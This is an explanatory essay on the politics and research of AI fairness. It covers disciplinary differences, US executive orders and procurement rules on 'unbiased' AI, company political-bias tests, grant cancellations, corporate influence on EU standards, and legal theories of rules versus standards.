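Lenders and Oloo's review shows that law and computer science cover the subject differently. They started with 6,027 search results and labelled each relevant paper by its application, the groups it discussed and its technology. Legal scholars wrote about a specific domain more often than computer scientists did. They were also more likely to focus on a particular group, such as women or disabled people, which only about 7% of computer scientists did. But legal papers were vaguer about the technology, and nearly all of them discussed either classification (software that sorts cases into categories) or "AI" in general.

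A lawyer who writes about "AI" in general may miss how a particular tool gathers data. Tax authorities, for example, can use software to collect information from the web. Younger people tend to leave more traces there than older people, so a fraud detector that relies on this information may single out younger people.

Computer scientists can miss problems that a group comparison doesn't reveal. Lenders and Oloo found only eight papers focused on disability. Schwartz and colleagues explain that under US law an employer may have to change a test so that a particular disabled person can take it. A test could have equal pass rates for disabled and non-disabled people and still unlawfully exclude someone who needed more time.

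Lenders and Oloo had hoped to include authors with both backgrounds in their comparison, but left them out because the fields people listed were an unreliable guide to their background. Many computer scientists had listed law mainly because fairness has legal implications. A funder that counts the disciplines listed on a team's application could likewise credit the team with a background it lacks.

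The fairness field's main conference has brought more disciplines together than most venues. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) analysed 224 papers from 2018 to 2021 by hand and with software, mapped who cited whom, and surveyed people connected with the conference. It classed 61% of the papers as science and engineering, 30% as humanities, social science or arts, and 10% as law. About a third used qualitative methods such as interviews.

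The subject matter was narrower than this mix suggests. Fairness was a topic in 69% of the papers, and most of those looked at differences in outcomes between groups. Few examined fair procedures. Only 23 papers used original real-world data. But the share of legal and social science work grew over the period, so the conference may look different now.

Survey respondents gave FAccT an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to ideas from other disciplines, but only 3.11 for how reviewers' mixed backgrounds affected the quality of peer review. One complained that people who encounter "a handful of papers, persons, and ideas" from another field think they can contribute to it. Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, and many had published at FAccT or reviewed for it, so the scores are weak evidence about the whole community. Still, even supporters of the conference apparently found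 it easier to learn from other disciplines than to judge their work.

### Empirical social science or formal definitions?

Narayanan wants researchers to use empirical social science to study the whole institution around a model, which he calls an "algorithmic bureaucracy". In his view, calling the algorithm itself fair is "effectively a category error".

Narayanan argues that anyone who builds a decision algorithm has to state its aims in advance. But the political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1959 that officials rarely work this way. They discover how much they value safety or freedom by choosing between particular policies. If nobody has settled the goals, the people building the software may choose whichever goals are easiest to program. For example, Narayanan notes that algorithms for allocating donated organs have favoured saving the most lives or years of life over other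 ideas of who deserves treatment, apparently without much public debate.

He recommends measuring how much choices harm the people affected, because better formulas won't solve this problem. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of certain crimes or spend various periods in jail. The answers implied that jailing someone before trial is justified only if that person is extremely likely to commit a serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people. A fairness metric would show only whether a tool made similar errors for each group. Answers about hypothetical crimes can't set a precise legal threshold, but they can help assess whether pretrial detention is justified.

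The same approach could help the bank. Suppose it wrongly refuses 200 good borrowers a year, and a better model costing €100,000 would reduce this to 180. If two people hired with the same money to hear appeals could correct 50 of the 200 refusals, hiring them would be the better choice. To find out, the bank would have to measure how many people appeal, how long each case takes and how often the reviewers are right. Narayanan has seen few attempts to measure the cost of such human involvement.

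There is also a good case for keeping mathematical work distinct. A proof can be checked, and it applies wherever its assumptions hold, so a theorem about two groups of borrowers can apply to two groups of patients. Narayanan himself says that formal work is rigorous and lets researchers make progress without first settling political disputes. He adds that scholars who took a broader view engaged less with technical detail, and so could often ask only blunt questions, such as which systems should exist at all.

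Specialisation helps with quality control too. Some of the people Laufer and colleagues surveyed wanted separate tracks and reviewers for different kinds of expertise. A sociologist shouldn't have to check a proof, and a computer scientist may not notice that an interviewer asked leading questions. If every fairness paper needed a theorem, a legal analysis and fieldwork, researchers would often do at least one of them badly.

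Separate mathematical work could become the whole field, as critics of FAccT's early years feared. A modest safeguard is to require authors to state their assumptions, such as that records are accurate or that officers follow the score. Selbst and colleagues ask for at least this much, and it would help readers decide when a result applies.

The disagreement is also smaller than Narayanan's title suggests, and is mostly about which questions are worth treating mathematically. Some of the work he recommends is highly mathematical, including Juan Carlos Perdomo's research on when a welfare agency should help more people rather than predict more accurately who needs help.

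A 2023 study of US tax audits, which Lenders and Oloo recommend as a model, needed both kinds of knowledge. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues, who included computer scientists, economists, lawyers and government tax analysts, had to estimate taxpayers' race because the records didn't include it. They found that the tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. In their simulations, selecting people for audit by looking for wrongly claimed tax credits tended to raise the audit rate for Black taxpayers, but selecting the people who had underreported the most tax did not.

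## When a government changes what counts as bias

The government analysts on that tax study worked for an administration that wanted to find such gaps. On his first day as president in 2021, Joe Biden told federal agencies to check whether their programmes disadvantaged people because of race or other characteristics. Donald Trump revoked the instruction on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

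Both presidents said they wanted less bias, but they meant very different things by it. The change offers only a rough test of how much official demands influence research, because chatbots were spreading at the same time and would have changed what researchers studied under any president.

### A research agreement without "AI fairness"

NIST, the US standards agency, runs a research consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. NIST's invitation to join, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), listed 17 kinds of expertise it sought, including "AI Fairness" and "Socio-technical methodologies".

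In March 2025 NIST gave its partners a revised agreement that left out the terms "AI fairness", "responsible AI" and "AI safety", according to *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025), which draws on a report in *Wired*. In the agreement, NIST asked scientists to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". In the previous version, it had encouraged them to look for discrimination in what models produce.

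NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. By October, NIST listed only 11 kinds of expertise. Besides the three terms removed in 2025, it had dropped socio-technical methods, trustworthy AI, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and the study of people working with AI. It had added security vulnerabilities. Many of the remaining entries now refer to "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, because an executive order of 29 September required NIST to use that term. A new term on the list therefore doesn't always mean new work. "AI Metrology", for example, became "Super Intelligence Metrology", presumably without any change to the measuring.

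The consortium's six task groups now cover draft standards for testing, the annotation of risks, evaluation methods, documentation, chemical and biological security, and "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations". Despite the last group's name, NIST describes its subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. The group aims to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Its name comes from a programme that the intelligence agencies' research arm started before Trump returned to office, so it isn't evidence that his officials redefined "bias" here.

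Fairness work could continue in the other groups. For example, a template for documenting datasets could easily include a field for which people the data cover. But outsiders will struggle to find out whether it does. Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe their participation only in fixed wording and should send drafts of op-eds to the agency for clearance. Even before the renaming, NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

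The direct effect on research was probably small. Federal agencies can't use this type of agreement to pay outside partners, so nobody lost a grant when "AI fairness" was removed from the list. But researchers could infer from the removal which words a federal funder might not want to see in their next proposal.

### Two executive orders

On 23 April 2025 Trump made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability, or liability for unequal effects, "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), he ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing the parts of any law that impose this liability. They had 45 days to review pending cases and 90 days to evaluate existing court orders and settlements. He also asked the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws of this kind. A president can't repeal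 a statute, so workers can still sue over unequal effects, but the 2026 rule applied the policy to lending.

The second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), also in the Federal Register, followed on 23 July. Under it, agencies may buy a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if its developers followed two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and admit uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it should be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star, described the order as the US government's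 first explicit attempt to shape the ideological behaviour of AI.

Under the order, DEI in AI includes suppressing facts about race or sex and discriminating by race or sex, which few fairness researchers would defend. It also includes using concepts such as "unconscious bias", "systemic racism" and "intersectionality". Intersectionality is the idea that someone can face a disadvantage as, say, a Black woman that neither Black men nor white women face, and it is why New York City's auditors have to report results for combinations of race and sex. The order doesn't forbid such an audit, because it covers what the government buys and not what researchers study, but a cautious scientist might still avoid the word "intersectionality".

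### The case for the change and the case against it

Trump opposes disparate impact because, he argues, the law should guarantee individuals an equal opportunity rather than equal results for groups. He says employers who can be sued over unequal results will balance their hires by race or give up tests that would have matched people to suitable jobs. That is a reasonable worry, since New Haven threw out a promotion exam because of its racial results. Supporters thought the April order mattered more than the closure of diversity programmes, which only reversed "the abuses of the last few years", in the words of the National Association of Scholars' *Trump Administration Ends Federal Disparate-Impact Theory Use*.

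The administration's order cites embarrassing examples from AI models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders when users asked for pictures. The order doesn't name the model, but Google apologised for similar pictures in February 2024 and suspended Gemini's ability to draw people. According to the order, another model refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but accepted the same request for other races. That is unequal treatment by almost any definition, including the ones fairness researchers use.

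Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes Trump at the signing as rejecting "woke Marxist lunacy". The order itself is more restrained. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate what private companies' models do, and objects only to the government buying models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

Critics, including the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights in *Trump's Executive Order: Fundamentally Misunderstanding the Law*, say the administration has the law wrong. Employers can defend a practice that produces unequal results by showing that the job requires it, and many have, although the April order describes a "near insurmountable" presumption of discrimination wherever results differ. Software makes the effects test more important, because a model has no intentions for a court to examine. If nobody may act on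 unequal results, a rejected applicant may have no other evidence of discrimination.

Smith mainly argues that these biases aren't a matter of ideology, because researchers can measure them. She and her colleagues tested ChatGPT on ten varieties of English. Compared with its replies to standard American and British English, its replies to the other varieties were 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension, and showed 9% less comprehension. OpenAI has replaced those models several times since, so the figures don't describe today's chatbots. But they show that the product served some customers badly, which a company would want to know whatever its politics.

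The two sides' best examples are quite similar. In another study Smith worked on, only 16% of the images that models produced of financial analysts included women, although women hold 43.9% of those jobs in the US. That share is inaccurate, as is a picture of a female pope, and a researcher could test for both errors by comparing a model's output with employment statistics or historical records.

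They would disagree about the remedy. An engineer who adjusts the model until 44% of the analysts it portrays are women makes it more accurate but also manipulates "sexual representation in model outputs", which the July order counts as DEI. Where an accurate prediction passes on an earlier disadvantage, as it can in lending, a commitment to truth doesn't settle whether anyone should correct it.

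### From "ideological neutrality" to a contract

Trump told his budget office to turn the two principles into guidance and to "avoid over-prescription". The office's director, Russell Vought, issued the guidance on 11 December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the principles but drops the neutrality principle's only example, "such as DEI", which had followed "ideological dogmas".

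Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's own bias tests, such as "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". Vought names no measure or acceptable score. Hickok (2026), writing for the website Lawfare, objected to letting vendors evaluate themselves. Brookings, a think tank, asked what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice.

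A European company faces much the same problem under Article 10 of the AI Act. In both cases officials named a goal and left the seller to decide how to measure it, but the EU at least has a committee writing a standard.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then tried to write the principles into its contracts. Its June 2026 draft drew more than 75 comments, many critical, as Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Many contractors resell or adapt other companies' models, and an industry coalition said these contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

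The GSA gave way on much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model respond factually and objectively, and they must report within seven days any change that materially increases "output bias". The government keeps the right to test a model for bias and for "unsolicited ideological content".

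Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, said the retreat showed "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people", a complaint fairness researchers have heard for years about the word "fair".

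The clause became mandatory on 19 October. The next day, the Pentagon sent its buyers a memo based on the principles the GSA had just played down. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that compliance is compulsory but that each part of the department can adapt the templates to its own purchases. A company could therefore sell the same chatbot to two agencies with different ideas of neutrality.

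### How two companies measured political bias

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in late 2025, after the July order but before Vought's guidance. OpenAI explained its test by saying that ChatGPT is useful for learning only if people trust it to be objective, and Anthropic said it wanted people across the political spectrum to find its model Claude fair. Both companies were selling to the federal government, so a commercial motive is plausible, but the dates alone can't show that the order caused either test.

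| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, covering 100 topics from five political angles | 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with each pair taking opposite sides |
| What counts against a model | Giving its own opinion, dismissing or inflaming the user, covering one side, refusing to answer | Answering one side with less depth, engagement or quality than the other |
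| Grader | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main result | GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than OpenAI's earlier models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66% |

The tests can score the same answers differently. Suppose one user asks why greedy bosses get away with starvation wages, and another asks why job-killing politicians keep raising the minimum wage. If a chatbot shares each user's anger, at equal length and with equal skill, it could score well on Anthropic's main measure because the two answers match. OpenAI's test would mark down both answers for inflaming the user.

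Even Anthropic's own measures rank models differently. Llama 4 came last for even-handedness, but it mentioned opposing views slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (31% of cases against 28%). Llama 4 could therefore seem better to someone who thinks neutrality means presenting both sides, and Claude to someone who thinks it means serving each side equally well. Lenders face the same kind of choice between equal selection rates and equal error rates. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

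OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about things other than politics. If one response in 1,000 dealt with a contested political question, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. The more useful finding was that the models stayed close to neutral on calmly worded questions and did worse on emotionally worded ones, especially those from the left.

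Neither test resolves the tension between the two principles in the July order. On some questions the evidence strongly favours one side, so a truthful model should give the other side a weaker answer. On Anthropic's pairs, that would count as uneven unless the company had left such questions out or the grader made allowances. Each company decided for itself which questions are open, which is a political judgement.

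This is still good research. The companies described their methods, and Anthropic released its test for others to run on any model. It also had GPT-5 grade the answers, to check that Claude wasn't favouring itself. Both tests suit a company that already has models, prompts and an automatic grader, and they don't require it to study whether a chatbot changes how anyone votes. Fairness metrics similarly suited laboratories with a public dataset.

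The companies may even have influenced the government. Vought's one example of a bias test, comparing answers to pairs of political prompts, is a method Anthropic had published four weeks earlier. This could be a coincidence, because researchers have used matched pairs to detect discrimination for decades, for instance by sending employers identical CVs under different names. But companies can also see an opportunity to influence rules before they are written, as the Dutch professor's insurer did when it hoped to "steer the discussion" ahead of legislation.

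### Grants that agencies found by keyword

Cancelled grants affected researchers far more directly than contract language did. In April 2025 NSF announced it was ending awards that no longer matched its priorities, including awards on DEI and misinformation. Other agencies were doing the same.

Federal agencies terminated more than a thousand research grants at the University of California, worth billions of dollars. In 2026, they admitted that they had first screened the grants for keywords related to diversity, gender, vaccine hesitancy and COVID-19, according to *White House admits it used keywords* (Zinshteyn, 2026).

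The university's researchers had sued in June 2025. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ordered NSF and two other agencies to restore the researchers' grants. She found it likely that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled some grants because of the viewpoints they associated with the work, and that their form letters hadn't properly explained the cancellations. In September she extended the order to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other agencies.

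Between those two rulings, the Supreme Court voted five to four in a separate case about NIH grants to let NIH stop paying while the case continued, because claims for grant money probably belong in a specialised court. Whether a project survived in 2025 could therefore depend on which court heard the case, and on whether its lawyers argued about money or free speech.

A keyword search is a poor way to find ideology. In February 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, published a list of more than 3,400 supposedly ideological NSF grants. ProPublica found that one of them was for research on the evolution of mint plants and had the word "diversify" in its summary. Keyword searches are especially likely to misclassify fair AI research, because "bias" and "discrimination" are ordinary technical terms in machine learning, where a classifier can be said to discriminate between cats and dogs.

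The keyword search would probably affect some kinds of fairness research more than others. An imaginary proposal called "Constrained optimisation for multi-group classifiers" might contain only algebra and could easily pass. Another, "Do hiring tools reject Black women?", could address the same disparity but would be easier to flag because it names the people concerned, as socially oriented research usually must. Screening by keyword would then favour the computational approach even if no official had a view on it. The University of California figures can't test this prediction because they combine public health, history and every other field.

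Renaming is just as hard to count. A researcher can replace "fairness across racial groups" with "reliability across subgroups" and run the same experiment. Plenty of computer scientists used such phrases before 2025 because they were more precise, so the words alone don't show who was disguising their topic. Finding out would require comparing a laboratory's proposals with its papers over several years. Topics could also shift without any pressure on researchers. For example, NSF's programme with Amazon had issued its last call for proposals in 2021.

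FAccT received a record number of submissions in 2026, which is no sign of a collapse. But the conference is international and covers much more than fairness, and many of those papers came from projects that began before the cuts.

Companies may continue some of this work for commercial reasons. Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, designed a scale of skin tones that Google uses to make its image software work better for darker-skinned people. He told the Associated Press in 2025 that a company selling to India, China and Africa would still want products that work for everybody. But he also said that funding for future projects could fall as the political mood changed.

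Any fall in academic research will take time to appear, because projects last three to five years. A laboratory that lost its funding in 2025 may keep publishing results from earlier work until about 2027, so the drop in its papers would show only after that.

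## Who fills in vague demands, and whether clearer ones would help

When officials ask for "fair" or "neutral" AI without defining the word, someone has to define it before anyone can test a system, and often that is the company selling the system. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers defined vague terms in civil rights law, and some researchers now use her theory to predict what companies will do with AI law.

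### Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity

Edelman argued that companies, as well as legislators and courts, help to make the law. She called this legal endogeneity, meaning that some of the law's content comes from the organisations it regulates, and set out the full argument in the book *Working Law* (2016).

The process starts with a broad and ambiguous law, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but didn't explain what employers had to do to comply. Personnel managers and lawyers came up with answers, such as written policies, diversity training and internal complaints procedures. They recommended these to one another as protection against lawsuits, at first with little support from the courts. Once most large employers had a complaints procedure, it looked like a sign of a responsible employer, whether or not it helped the people who complained.

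Employers' lawyers then presented these procedures in court as evidence of good faith. Judges at first only mentioned them, later treated them as relevant, and eventually sometimes inferred from them that the employer hadn't discriminated. In 1998 the Supreme Court made this idea from personnel departments part of the law. It gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the worker had unreasonably failed to use the employer's procedures.

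In *When organizations rule*, Edelman and her colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to such procedures. This is good evidence for the last step of the theory but weaker evidence that the deference did harm, because a court opinion rarely shows how well a procedure worked, and a judge may be right to trust a good one.

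Judges can also reject an employer's procedures and find the employer liable, as *Organizations and Law*, Talking About Organizations' podcast guide to Edelman's work, points out. Other scholars accept Edelman's theory but doubt that the outcome is always bad. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) argues that managers' versions of the law don't always harm equality at work, and *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) asks when largely symbolic procedures might be effective.

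### How far the theory fits fair AI

The EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" measures against bias, and companies have to work out what that means while the technical standards are unfinished. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* describes how this could affect a court case. Suppose a government agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud, and no public body has said how many false accusations are acceptable. The agency or its supplier writes a document setting its own limit. If the system later accuses innocent people, that document may be the only standard the court has.

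For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the US who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. These employees had little authority over products. They could win arguments by warning colleagues about regulation or by presenting an ethical problem as a fault in the product, but problems they couldn't frame in either way were hard to get fixed. Like Edelman's personnel managers, they had reasons to emphasise legal risk.

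Ahlawat and colleagues go further and say it is "clear that AI policy is subject to legal endogeneity". Their interviews can't establish this, because they cover only what happens inside companies. Confirming the theory would require evidence that judges or regulators have come to accept companies' fairness practices as compliance. Edelman's team studied this in employment cases, but nobody seems to have done the same for AI, and there may not yet be enough rulings to try.

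US lending comes closest to showing that companies' habits can shape what regulators expect. Many lenders made only a limited search for fairer models, and some of the people Black and colleagues interviewed thought examiners accepted this. But examiners' files are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether lenders' habits changed what examiners expected. The biggest recent change in lending law also came from a new administration, not from lenders' paperwork.

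Just Security's main example is partly evidence against the theory, because it shows that a determined regulator can overrule the way companies and agencies first interpret a vague law. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, and its risk-scoring software disproportionately singled out parents with immigrant backgrounds. Just Security blames the lack of a published standard covering errors and human review. Such a standard might have exposed the problem earlier. But when the Dutch data protection authority investigated, it found the use of nationality data discriminatory under existing law and later imposed a fine, rather than deferring to the tax authority's idea of good practice.

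### Who writes the European standards

Europe's AI standards committee, JTC 21, is supposed to settle what vague demands mean before companies do, but many of its members work for companies. The committee doesn't publish a membership list, so the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory searched online and found 143 people who said they were involved (*Bias baked in*, 2025). Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55%. Universities and think tanks accounted for 23 (16%) and civil society for 13 (9%). Four of the 143 worked for Microsoft at the time, and four for IBM.

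These figures are approximate. Consultants have a commercial reason to advertise their membership on LinkedIn, so the search may overrepresent them. A headcount also doesn't show who influenced the text.

Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees described more specifically how large companies gain influence. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous participant had seen people from seven countries voice similar opinions and then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who had long taken part in standard-setting, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

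The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that an industry majority was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that civil society had more experts here than in work on other safety laws. The first point is reasonable, because people who build systems know which tests are practical. But deciding how large a gap between ethnic groups is acceptable takes a different kind of knowledge.

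The European Commission's own oversight is limited. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it said that seven of its officials were registered with the committee as non-voting observers. The Commission can refuse to endorse a finished standard, but it cannot interfere with the technical content as long as the standard meets the law's requirements. It had also told Corporate Europe Observatory that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts belonged to, though it does receive a report every six months on how well different groups are represented.

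The draft standard on bias gives mixed evidence of corporate influence. It lets companies choose their own metric and tolerance, flexibility they would probably want. But it also requires them to show that their systems stay within that tolerance, which is a stricter test than a committee trying to protect them would probably have written.

### Lobbying over the law itself

Companies also try to influence laws before anyone writes a standard. The AI Act lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, which Corporate Europe Observatory describes as an important lobbying victory for industry.

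An early draft of a related document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved this risk to an optional list. The final code, published that July, lists four risks that these developers must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It still asks them to consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks.

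Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* accuses large technology companies of fighting "tooth and nail" against rules for advanced models, but that doesn't prove they caused this change. There was also a case for the change, because discrimination usually depends on how someone uses a model, and a developer can't test every bank's or employer's use in advance. Even so, the change gave developers less reason to pay for research on discrimination in general-purpose models.

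### When researchers supply the content

Researchers sometimes define fairness before a regulator or company does. For *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of face-analysis software, Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each by sex and skin type and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products misidentified the sex of up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. No law required companies to report errors for combinations of sex and skin type, but the study gave companies, journalists and politicians specific error rates to ask about.

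Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test the following year and found that all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by about 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't tested, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. That comparison makes it likely that the publicity caused much of the improvement, although Amazon and Kairos may have differed from the other companies in other ways.

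In December 2019, NIST published a much larger test, of 189 algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. It covered face recognition, which checks whether two pictures show the same person, whereas *Gender Shades* covered software that guesses a person's sex. Many of the algorithms wrongly matched pictures of different people 10 to 100 times more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no such gap between Asian and white faces, so the problem wasn't inevitable.

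*Gender Shades* probably made NIST's work more prominent, but NIST had already reported differences by sex and age in the early 2000s.

Researchers, like regulators, can narrow the debate by setting a clear measure. Software that guesses people's sex would pass the *Gender Shades* test if it were equally accurate for every group the paper compared, but it might still misclassify transgender people, and some people would object to its existence. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering such a feature.

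Most researchers don't produce a number that attracts this much attention, and people often advise them to "translate" their findings for policymakers by writing shorter papers in plainer language. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) use two case studies of sociotechnical research in AI policy to argue that this advice overlooks how complicated policymaking is. They conclude that researchers also need meaningful relationships with policymakers.

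This is plausible, because an official who knows a researcher can ask what a finding means for the clause they are drafting, which no summary could anticipate. But two cases can't show how much relationships matter compared with clear writing or good timing. Relationships also take time to build, and a large company can pay staff to do it, while a university researcher usually has to fit it around other duties. If access to policymakers depends on personal contact, the imbalance on the standards committee may appear elsewhere.

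### Rules and standards in law

Whether officials should be more precise is an old question in law. In 1992 Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor, compared rules with standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because drivers know beforehand what the law requires. A ban on driving "at an excessive speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was excessive. This use of "standard" is confusing in fair AI, where a European technical standard could contain precise rules.

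Kaplow argued that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply. Suppose a regulator could spend €2 million developing a precise bias test that each company can run for €5,000. Or it could spend €200,000 writing a duty to take "appropriate" measures, and each company would then spend €50,000 on lawyers and consultants to interpret it. For n companies, the total costs are:

Rule: €2,000,000 + €5,000n

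Standard: €200,000 + €50,000n

The rule and the standard cost the same when n = 40. With 1,000 companies, the rule would cost €7 million and the standard €50.2 million. Kaplow therefore favoured rules for situations that are common and similar, and standards for those that are rare or vary widely. By this reasoning, a rule makes more sense for card lending than for the few systems that allocate donated organs.

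The calculation doesn't account for the quality of the test, and a poor test applied 1,000 times could do a lot of damage. In Kaplow's account, a court gives a standard its content after people act. But Edelman's work suggests that if judges defer to what companies already do, much of that content comes from the companies before any court has considered it.

### The case for clearer demands

Supporters argue that clear rules reduce the need for coordination. A laboratory that knows which measure a bank must report doesn't have to negotiate one with the bank, the funder and a regulator. US lenders' experience partly supports this. Guidance on estimating race made testing easier, while the lack of guidance on how much accuracy lenders could acceptably lose led to long arguments. But a rule can't provide data or staff, and a funder could state exactly what fieldwork it wants without paying enough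 for anyone to do it.

Clear rules should also make results comparable, but they have to specify the data as well as the calculation. NIST's face recognition results could be compared because it ran every algorithm on the same photographs. New York City's hiring audits all use impact ratios, but employers supply different data, so a ratio of 0.85 at one company may not mean the same as 0.85 at another.

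Another argument for clear rules is that they are harder to evade. A good test, which Just Security proposes, is whether a regulator can judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. A requirement to take "appropriate measures" fails unless someone defines the phrase. A numerical limit passes, but companies can still avoid it if, like New York employers, they decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Companies can also learn from a precise limit how much they can discriminate without penalty.

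### The case against

The most common objection to clearer demands is that a clear target narrows what people work on. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a study of how to monitor hiring software, describes fairness metrics as valuable for identifying risks, while accepting that none can settle whether a system is lawful in Europe. The objection is therefore much weaker when a bad score leads to further questions than when the score alone decides the outcome. Rules can also be complicated, as Kaplow pointed out, so a regulator could require several measures, or different ones for lending and hiring.

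Critics also worry that clear rules keep outdated methods in use. US agencies wrote the four-fifths rule in 1978 for employers using paper tests, and it ended up in software nobody had foreseen. But vague demands can do this too. Many American lenders kept removing one variable at a time from their models long after engineers thought the method had stopped working, even though no regulation required it. A rule with a fixed review date might be easier to change than an informal practice that nobody is responsible for.

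The objection that clear rules exclude other views is harder to answer. Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, including developers, researchers and activists, for *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* and found that AI ethics work based on numbers or automation had gained some legitimacy, while work based on people's lived experience had not. A rule that requires only a number would probably strengthen this preference. For example, a rejected loan applicant who can explain why the bank's records are wrong would have no way to report that under such a rule.

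Vague demands don't give borrowers a say either, because the people with time to interpret them are mostly companies and their consultants. *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* warns that current approaches to managing AI risk suit large companies and their technical experts without reducing harm enough. Requiring a bank to hear from applicants it refused would be clearer and more inclusive than asking it to be "socio-technical".

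### Is "fairness" an empty word?

Some vagueness may be useful. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied how people worked together at a natural history museum in Berkeley, California, between 1907 and 1939. The director wanted evidence for a theory of evolution, the museum's patron wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife, and trappers wanted money. They needed to agree on which animal had been caught and where, but not on why it mattered.

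Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects. Different groups can use a boundary object in their own ways, but it keeps enough of a common identity for them to work together. The groups share a loose definition of it, and each group makes that definition more precise for its own use.

People can study "fairness" together without first agreeing on a definition. To a computer scientist, an unfair loan refusal might mean that a good borrower received a low score. A loan officer might think of an error in the applicant's file, and a consumer group might think of someone who has never had the chance to build a credit history. All three could still study the same 200 refused applications and learn from one another.

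This answers the charge that the word is empty, but only when each group has its own precise meaning. If a company promises fairness but can't describe any result that would count as unfair, its use of the word is empty. Star herself later complained that people were using "boundary object" for anything with several meanings and ignoring how the groups worked together.

Cooperation at the museum depended on strict instructions as well as a loose purpose. Collectors had to record the place, date and habitat of each animal in a set way, or the director could not use the specimen.

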